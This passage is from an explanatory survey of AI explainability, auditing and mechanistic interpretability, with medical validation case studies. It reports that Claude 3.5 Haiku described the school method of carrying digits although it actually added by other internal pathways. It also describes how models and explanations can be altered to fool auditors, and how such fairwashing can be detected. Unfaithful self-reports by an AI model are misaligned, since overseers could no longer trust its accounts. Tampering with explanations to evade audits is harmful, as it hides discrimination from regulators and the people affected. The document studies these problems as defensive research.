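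### Many explanations for one decision

The supplier can make a model look sound without lying, because explanation methods disagree with one another, each has settings to choose, and there is usually no single correct answer to compare them with. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, each describing a different change that would have reversed the decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. If a rejected applicant would have been approved either as a member of that group or with double the income, the bank could truthfully mention only the income and hide the discrimination.

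SHAP compares a person with a reference group, which the supplier can also choose. In a toy example, Bordt and colleagues switched the reference from one group to the whole dataset, and almost all the attribution moved from one feature to another. The choice of model can also change the explanation. A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions for a diabetes dataset, but could have quite different explanations for the same prediction.

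An explanation can match the model on every case and still mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that always have the same value. The model outputs yes when the second feature is at least zero, but the explanation attributes this to the first. The model and the explanation agree on every case that can occur. But if the model should not use the second feature, the explanation hides the problem. Real features rarely match exactly, but one can often act as a proxy for another, as a postcode can for race.

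### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means presenting an explanation that makes an unfair or unsound model look acceptable. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Fairwashing* using substitute models, short lists of rules that imitate an opaque model and serve as its explanation. They measured unfairness as the difference in the rate of positive predictions between two groups. If a model gives positive predictions to 30% of men and 17% of women, its unfairness is 0.13.

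Researchers found substitute models that made two opaque models look fairer than they were. The first opaque model predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its substitute had an unfairness of 0.058 and gave the same answer in 90.8% of cases. The second predicted reoffending. Its substitute reduced the apparent unfairness between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.080, but matched the model in only 74.8% of cases. A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the census model and the least important in its substitute.

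An auditor who compared the answers would notice a substitute that is wrong a quarter of the time. The census result is more worrying, because even an honestly built substitute could easily disagree with the model in 9% of cases. Agreement was slightly lower for people outside the group the rules were built to explain, but *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) reports that such substitutes can carry over to new cases.

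Single decisions were easier to disguise. Aïvodji and colleagues tested 2,634 women in the census data whom the model had rejected. For each one, they found a substitute model that gave the same answer and showed no unfairness among similar people.

### Models altered to mislead standard methods

A supplier could also alter the model itself so that standard explanation methods misrepresent it. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on real data but almost any chosen attributions. The proof assumes that real data vary in far fewer ways than the inputs could. In one demonstration, a loan classifier relied mainly on gender, but its attributions highlighted other features.

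Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, obtained a similar result for feature visualisations, which are pictures generated to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible so that people can see what the unit responds to. The researchers made the visualisations show arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units in one layer produce nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

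Both papers show that such tampering is possible, but not that suppliers do it, and Geirhos and colleagues say it may rarely be plausible. Still, the papers show that an auditor cannot rule it out by measuring accuracy. Running a standard explanation method personally is not enough either, because the method can work as designed and still give a misleading picture of an altered model.

### Law students and an unsound bail model

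Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether misleading explanations change people's judgement. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted.

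In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender included | Jail and missed court dates included | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
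| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving race and gender out of the explanation made most students willing to deploy a model that almost nobody accepted after seeing how it worked. All three explanations matched the model closely, so differences in their accuracy do not account for the result. The students had also been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

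Only about ten people saw each version, enough to show a difference between 9.1% and 88% but not between 70% and 88%. The study also did not include a sound model, so it cannot show how well people tell good models from bad ones. Another six students could explore several explanations, including ones organised by race or gender, and only one trusted the model. This suggests that letting people ask their own questions helps, but six people are too few to be sure.

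### Letting the auditor choose the tests

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the supplier's explanations and test the decisions directly. The auditor can check for discrimination, for example, by running the model on an independent set of applicants and comparing approval rates. The result doesn't depend on the supplier's choice of explanation method, settings or reference data.

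Explanations could still make an audit more efficient. In experiments, *XAudit* (2022) found that they considerably reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed. But it did not resolve what happens when the explanations are wrong, which is the main concern when the supplier has something to hide.

The auditor also needs to choose the cases. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes research in which a hand-picked sample made a biased system look fair while still resembling the original data. A company might also give an auditor different answers from those it gives customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests for this by checking the company's answers against a second, imperfect source. On census data, the test detected one kind of manipulation 80% of the time and another 57%, so a clean result is only moderately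 reassuring.

### How much access an auditor needs

Some auditors cannot query the model freely. A consumer group, for instance, might only have the decisions and explanations that its members received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many cases such a group would need in order to check whether the explanations match the model.

An explanation can be treated as a simple rule meant to describe the model in a region around one person. To check the rule, an auditor needs other people from the same region. If λ is the smallest share of the population that any explanation covers, the number of cases required grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. When an explanation covers one applicant in a million, the auditor would need about a million cases to expect one other person in its region.

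Regions can be much smaller than that. In a mathematical example with d features, the researchers show that a linear explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Such checks are more realistic for tables with few features, where one rule can cover many people. Even then, passing only shows that the explanations agree with the model's outputs, and Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such explanations can mislead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors of complex models need more access, perhaps to the model's weights or training data.

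### Interventions and realistic inputs

An auditor who has a model's weights can choose how to compute attributions and can switch off internal components. But if the model has been altered to give misleading attributions, the auditor will get the same ones as anyone else. The auditor therefore needs to compare the attributions with the results of interventions, such as changing only the recorded gender on a loan application.

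If changing the gender on an application doesn't change the decision, the model may still rely on something that stands in for gender. The altered application also has to be realistic. Bordt and colleagues point out that a supplier can change how a model treats unrealistic inputs without affecting its decisions about real people, so a test on such inputs may not reflect how the model works in use.

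Anders and colleagues apply the same principle to attributions. Suppose tax is always 40% of income. An attribution might still describe what would happen if tax rose while income stayed fixed, but no such applicants exist. Their method removes this part of the attribution and keeps only the part that lies along directions in which real data vary. They show in theory and in experiments that the resulting attributions are much harder to manipulate. However, the auditor has to estimate those directions from data, and a poor estimate would weaken the protection. The method also cannot show which of two perfectly correlated features the model uses.

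Geirhos and colleagues propose a check for feature visualisations. An auditor feeds the visualisation for a class such as "cat" back into the network and compares the units it activates with those that real photographs of cats activate. If the two differ greatly, the visualisation is weak evidence of how the network handles photographs. But ordinary, unaltered networks also processed visualisations and photographs along largely different paths, so failing the check doesn't show that anyone tampered with the network.

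### Detecting a fairwashed substitute

Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, asked whether an auditor can tell a fairwashed substitute from an honest one. Honest substitutes can also make a model look fairer than it is. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the substitute also approves, and F the share of its refusals that the substitute approves by mistake. If T and F are the same for both groups, then

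hidden unfairness = model's unfairness × (1 + F − T)

Suppose a model approves 50% of men and 30% of women, and T is 0.9 and F is 0.1 for both. The substitute approves 50% of men (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) and 34% of women (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, although nobody tried to hide it. This effect disappears only if the substitute is perfect or the model itself is fair.

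To bring the approval rates closer together, a deliberately fairwashed substitute has to make more mistakes in women's favour, more mistakes against men, or both, so T and F differ between the groups. The researchers' detector measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistic that is zero when the error patterns are identical, and raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold. The detector needs only the two models' outputs and each person's group.

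In tests on three datasets, the divergence rose as fairwashing became more severe. The protection this gives depends on the threshold. For one model that predicts reoffending, with an unfairness of 0.214, a supplier who knew about the detector could present a substitute with no apparent unfairness and keep the divergence below a threshold of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the lowest unfairness the supplier could show was 0.107. The stricter threshold would therefore still let the supplier hide half of the unfairness, and a threshold that is too strict would flag honest substitutes.

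An auditor with the data to run this detector can also calculate the model's own approval gap for the same people, which tests more directly whether the model is unfair. The detector is useful for checking whether the supplier's explanation can be believed.

### Proving that an explanation came from the model

Many companies keep their models secret, which would let them use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or replace the model after an audit. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent this without revealing the model's weights. It works with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on randomly chosen nearby inputs.

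1. The supplier publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that reveals nothing about the weights but fixes them, so the supplier cannot change them later without detection. The settings for LIME are either public or fixed in the same way.
2. A customer submits a case along with a random number. The software combines this with a random number that the supplier committed to earlier, so neither side can choose the nearby inputs to suit itself.
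3. The supplier returns the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it.
4. The customer's software checks the proof.

For small neural networks, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. A variant of LIME designed to give more meaningful explanations took nearly five minutes per proof. These networks had only two layers of 16 units, so the results don't show that the method is practical for a large image classifier or language model.

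A valid proof guarantees that the committed model produced both the prediction and the explanation, and that the supplier ran LIME correctly, but not that the explanation is informative. If a bank committed to a model altered to hide its use of gender, it could run LIME correctly, get a harmless-looking explanation, and prove that it had done so. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that proofs of how the supplier trained the model could help. Even if the model is unaltered, an explanation with a valid proof can miss a shortcut for any of the reasons in the previous section.

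Other evidence is needed to show that an explanation is informative, such as interventions that confirm the features it names and find no others. The commitment makes that evidence more useful because customers can verify that the auditor tested the same model that makes decisions about them.

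## Understanding the whole mechanism or explaining one output

An explanation can come from the right model and pass every intervention test but still cover only one output. An account of the whole mechanism describes how the model computes its outputs in general and, if complete, shows how it will behave on untried inputs. Readable additive models come with such an account. For neural networks, researchers have to recover it from the weights, and their clearest successes have been with very small networks.

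### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, and answered nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

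The researchers worked out from the weights how it does this. The network treats each number as a position on a circle and stores the sine and cosine of its angle. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The network then finds the angle of the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

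sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1. With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high. For 100 + 50, for example, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 with k = 14. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 35, the answer 45 scores −0.99. If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5, and the answer 45 would total about 1.4.

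Because 113 is prime, no wrong answer can score exactly 1 for any of these values. This proves, as no collection of per-input explanations could, that the formula is correct for every pair, including the roughly 8,900 the network never trained on.

The argument applies to the network only if the network uses the formula. Nanda and colleagues found that the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When they kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the network's loss (a measure of error) fell by 70%, so the unexplained part had slightly harmed performance. Removing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with simple formulas, and accuracy did not change.

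Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers follow its development. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, but test results alone would not have shown this progress because the loss on new pairs stayed flat during that period.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* found the same identities in an image-generating network that had learned modular addition from pictures. But Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder tasks.

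### Proving a minimum accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs, not just experiments, to assess model performance. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists, few enough to test them all, and the models got 99.92% of them right on average.

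The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so a list is likely to be difficult when several of its numbers are just below the largest. In the list 59, 59, 59, 60, the 60 gets only about 53% of the attention. The copying step is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of lists.

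The researchers used this knowledge to prove a lower bound on accuracy without running every list. Wherever a proof does not account for part of the model, it assumes that this part behaves in the most harmful way possible. The average results were:

| Proof | Knowledge of the model used | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | None | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
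| Check simplified lists | Which parts matter and how they connect | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check fewer cases | How attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | As above, but used less fully | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover the list 10, 25, 60, 40, it checks lists made from 60, 40 and 10, and from 60, 40 and 25. If the model gets all of those right, it must also get the original list right, partly because attention produces a weighted average.

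The refinement in the third proof shows how understanding a model tightens a bound. Suppose two parts of a model both depend on the same number y. When y is 1, the first part contributes 10 and the second 0, and when y is 2, the first contributes 0 and the second 10, so the total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gives a lower bound of 0, although the two parts are never both 0. A researcher who knows that the second part varies mainly with y can move that variation into the calculation for the first part and recover the bound of 10.

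Proofs of the same length also gave tighter bounds for models that matched the explanation more closely. Because the method is valid for any model of this type, a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. A model with a bound of 70% may therefore be wrong less than 30% of the time. With the costs used earlier in the accept-or-review rule, a user needs a probability above 0.95 to accept an output unchecked. For lists drawn at random, the second proof gives a bound just above that threshold, while the third does not reach it, even though both proofs apply to the same models.

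The main obstacle is error that has no recognisable pattern. Approximating one matrix in the model caused little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each of that matrix's components and assumed the worst case at every step, the combined error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. In a network with many layers, the errors could build up at more steps.

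### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models may not contain anything as tidy as the circle. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models answered prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It used activation patching to find the circuit responsible, then examined the circuit's individual neurons. In Llama3-8B, the main example, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers (roughly 1.5% of the layer) were enough for correct answers.

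Most of these neurons implement a simple rule. One becomes active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each rule favours many answers, and the right answer usually scores highest because more of the active rules favour it. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems.

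This explanation is detailed, but it supports much weaker predictions than the trigonometric formula does, because a collection of overlapping rules doesn't guarantee that the right answer will get the most support. When Nikankin and colleagues tried to explain the model's mistakes, they found that more rules applied, on average, to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. The rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, on average, on the problems the model got wrong, but such a small difference is unlikely to tell a user which sums to check.

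The rules might also reflect how these models process numbers. Llama3-8B processes each number up to 1,000 as a single unit, and the researchers note that models processing one digit at a time could work differently.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, split the work between pathways in a similar way. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

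The model's explanation gave a correct way to add the numbers but did not accurately describe how the model added them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. A user therefore cannot rely on a model's own account to know how it works, even when every step in the account is valid.

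### What partial understanding supports

Partial knowledge of a model can apply to more than one input. Lindsey and colleagues found that the component that handles 6 + 9 was also active in an academic citation, where the model had to work out the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When they replaced this component with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who understood the component could predict the effect of changing it in text that contained no written sum, without understanding the rest of the model.

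Understanding one mechanism does not reveal what the rest of the model does. Suppose an understood mechanism handles 90% of inputs by itself and is right on 99% of those. Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 89.1%, if the model is wrong on all the other inputs, to 99.1%, if it is right on all of them. If users can recognise the inputs that the mechanism handles, they can rely on the model for those and review the others. But the calculation assumes that no other part of the model interferes, which is hard to check. Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but they measured this on problems that the model had answered correctly, so the circuit would not necessarily be right on 96% of new problems.

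Partial understanding therefore justifies caution better than it justifies reliance. One confirmed shortcut is enough reason to send a group of cases to review, whatever else the model does, but finding a sound pathway does not rule out an unsound one beside it. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it first identified Texas and then Austin. When they replaced the internal signal for Texas with one for California, it answered Sacramento. But they also found signs that a more direct association between Dallas and Austin was operating at the same time.

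They also gave the model a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and asked which other symptom to check. The model internally represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the description did not name, and suggested asking about problems with vision. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. This is good evidence that the diagnosis influenced that answer. In another case, involving breathlessness and swollen ankles, they could not tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another. They warn that such results do not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

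Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also relies on an approximate copy of the model and produces a separate diagram for each prompt. Inferring a general mechanism from these diagrams requires further evidence that the same components have the same function on other prompts, which the citation experiment provided for 6 + 9.

### When several mechanisms fit the evidence

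Even when a mechanism fits all the evidence, other mechanisms may fit it equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. Standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to emotion because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Probes and even causal analyses, like the attributions and sparse autoencoders discussed earlier, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

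Méloux and colleagues argue that the field needs to ask whether its questions are identifiable, meaning whether the evidence could single out one answer even in principle. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate by stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

How much it matters which account of a mechanism is right depends on the use. For example, an alarm might sound when exactly one of two sensors is on. It might count the active sensors and check that the total is one, or it might check whether either sensor is on while the other is off. Both accounts predict the same result for all four combinations, so someone who only wants to know when the alarm will sound can use either. An engineer who wants to change the alarm needs to know which is right, because the two mechanisms have different parts.

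The danger for users comes from explanations that predict the same outputs on the tested inputs but different outputs on later ones, like the rules based on shape and position in the stars-and-moons experiment. The most useful alternative to test is therefore one that predicts a different output in conditions where the model will be used. Proved bounds avoid part of the problem because they hold for the inputs they cover, even if the explanation behind them is not the only one that fits.

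Different networks can also learn different mechanisms for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different ways of doing modular addition. A developer who retrains a model therefore cannot assume that the old explanation still applies. Gross and colleagues interpreted one of their 151 models in detail, then took measurements that showed the explanation held for all of them.

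### How much of a large network people can understand

Some sceptics think that people will only ever completely understand toy models, because if they could follow everything a network does, they could write it as an ordinary program and would not need the network. Networks are useful because they pick up more regularities than anyone can list, so on this view users will never fully understand a useful one. Rudin similarly argues that a perfect explanation would make an opaque model unnecessary.

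But understanding a mechanism once someone has found it may be much easier than inventing it. Nobody designed the circle method that the modular addition network uses, yet anyone who knows trigonometry can follow it. One person also doesn't have to understand every part, since software can do much of the analysis.

Until recently, individual neurons seemed hard to interpret because many appeared to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing circuits through the original neurons gave as sparse a description as using the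 autoencoders.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be gradual extensions of one idea, as when a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

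A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the claim more formally. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons do combine unrelated roles.

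Anthropic published similar findings in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

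These results weaken the case that large networks are unreadable in principle, but a reader still has to combine a great many parts. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sections of one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed to predict one token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. At one minute per neuron description, a person would need more than 4,700 hours to read the descriptions for a single token in the largest model.

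Some of the difficulty may also lie in the residual stream, the channel through which a transformer's layers pass information to one another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that the neurons are probably free of superposition but expects something like it in the residual stream.

In the arithmetic study, Nikankin and colleagues could describe 91% of the important neurons but still could not say clearly which sums the model would get wrong, so having readable neurons does not guarantee that a model is predictable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one of the original aims of interpretability research was to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in those situations, when users most need to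 know whether to rely on the model.

If AI agents write the descriptions, people also need a way to check them without reading them all. Proved bounds could help because, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes, they can test a mechanistic explanation however researchers obtained it. People could then decide whether to rely on an agent's explanation based on the accuracy it could guarantee, even if no one had followed every step. Gross and colleagues have demonstrated such bounds only for one-layer networks that pick the largest number from a short list.

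## Inspecting a model's workings compared with testing it on new data

Anyone with labelled X-rays can measure how often a hospital's X-ray classifier is right, although nobody can yet prove a useful bound on its accuracy. Many medical researchers consider such measurements a better reason to rely on a classifier than any account of how it works.

### The case for testing

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people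 at high risk of lung cancer, and ended the trial early because those people developed more cancer than the control group. One view drawn from these cases is that an explanation of how a model works is also a theory that could be wrong, so hospitals should approve a model for a particular task because it has done well on that task in careful tests.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. A doctor who sees part of a lung highlighted in a heatmap may assume that the model found whatever a doctor would have looked for there. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead. Their criticism concerns explanations of individual outputs used in patient care, so developers could still use explanations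 to search for faults. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* adds that a rule requiring explanations for opaque medical devices would in practice produce only explanations constructed after the fact.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an output if the process behind it usually gives correct results, even if no one understands that process. Evidence of reliability can include validation or a record of successful use. Critics replied that a justified belief about a diagnosis does not determine what a doctor ought to do. In their *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma also list the worry that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

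Another difficulty is that a process is reliable only for some set of cases. The pneumothorax network was much more reliable on films with a chest drain than on those without, and no one could have told from its overall test results that the films should be grouped this way.

A test also covers only the conditions that its data happen to include, and a fall in accuracy does not reveal its own cause.

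### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, show that finding that cause can take a lot of work. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana to train and test neural networks that detect pneumonia. They kept the Indiana X-rays for external validation.

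| Training films | AUC on new films from the same source | AUC on films from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695; Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717; Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Performance was significantly lower outside the training hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The exceptions were the two networks each trained on a single hospital system and tested in Indiana. Their results are weak evidence that performance held steady, because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia.

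The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test films, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. As with the US and UK mammograms, the network could raise its combined score by recognising where a film came from, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH films. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

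A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right. Cropping out the marker would still have left enough information to identify the hospital. In a sample of NIH films, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per film were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

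That result shows that the films contain the information, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 cases, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the cases had pneumonia, and only the split of those pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
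|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the networks did on data from familiar hospitals, but the gain never carried over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks learned to use the hospital as a shortcut. Without the experiment, someone who saw an AUC fall from 0.931 to 0.815 could have blamed different patients, different scanners or inconsistent labels, each of which would need a different remedy.

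The size of a drop in performance can also mislead. The performance of the network trained on both sources dropped more than that of the other two when they were tested in Indiana, but its AUC there was still the highest of the three at 0.815, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. A hospital choosing among the three should give more weight to their results on patients like its own than to how far each network's performance dropped.

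A model used only at the hospital that built it can still predict disease partly from where in the hospital an X-ray was taken. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

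### The Epic sepsis model

External validation can expose failures that don't appear in a supplier's own figures. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

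The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model detected 33% of the patients with sepsis. It would have raised an alert during 18% of stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Alerts on a random 18% of stays would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model was better than chance, but staff would have had to investigate many false alarms to benefit from it.

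Kamran and colleagues (2024) later found a likely reason in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, which also used Michigan data. When they counted only scores from before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis, the model ranked patients no better than guessing. The researchers think that some of its inputs, such as the tests and treatments doctors order, reflect the doctors' suspicion. If so, the model was partly repeating what staff already knew, much as the pneumothorax network recognised patients who had already received a drain. The researchers could show this without access to the model's internals, but they had to suspect that the model relied on this cue before they could test for it by sorting the scores by time.

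Epic has since revised the model. In October 2022, the news organisation STAT reported that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. The Michigan figures describe the original model, so they should not be applied to a retrained one. Each hospital's retrained version needs its own test.

### Which failures each approach catches

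Neither approach catches everything, and their blind spots differ.

| Failure | Testing on new data | Inspecting the model |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut that works at every test site | Misses it, unless someone sorts the results by the cue | Can reveal it, if the method picks up that kind of cue |
| A shortcut that is absent at one site | Shows lower performance there, but not the cause | Can reveal the cue before data from that site are available |
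| A drift in the mix of patients | Detects its effects if the test data are recent | Cannot detect it, but can suggest which changes would matter |
| Poor calibration | Measures it directly | Rarely reveals it |
| A label that measures the wrong thing | Misses it if the test labels have the same fault | Sometimes reveals it through a pattern that makes no sense |

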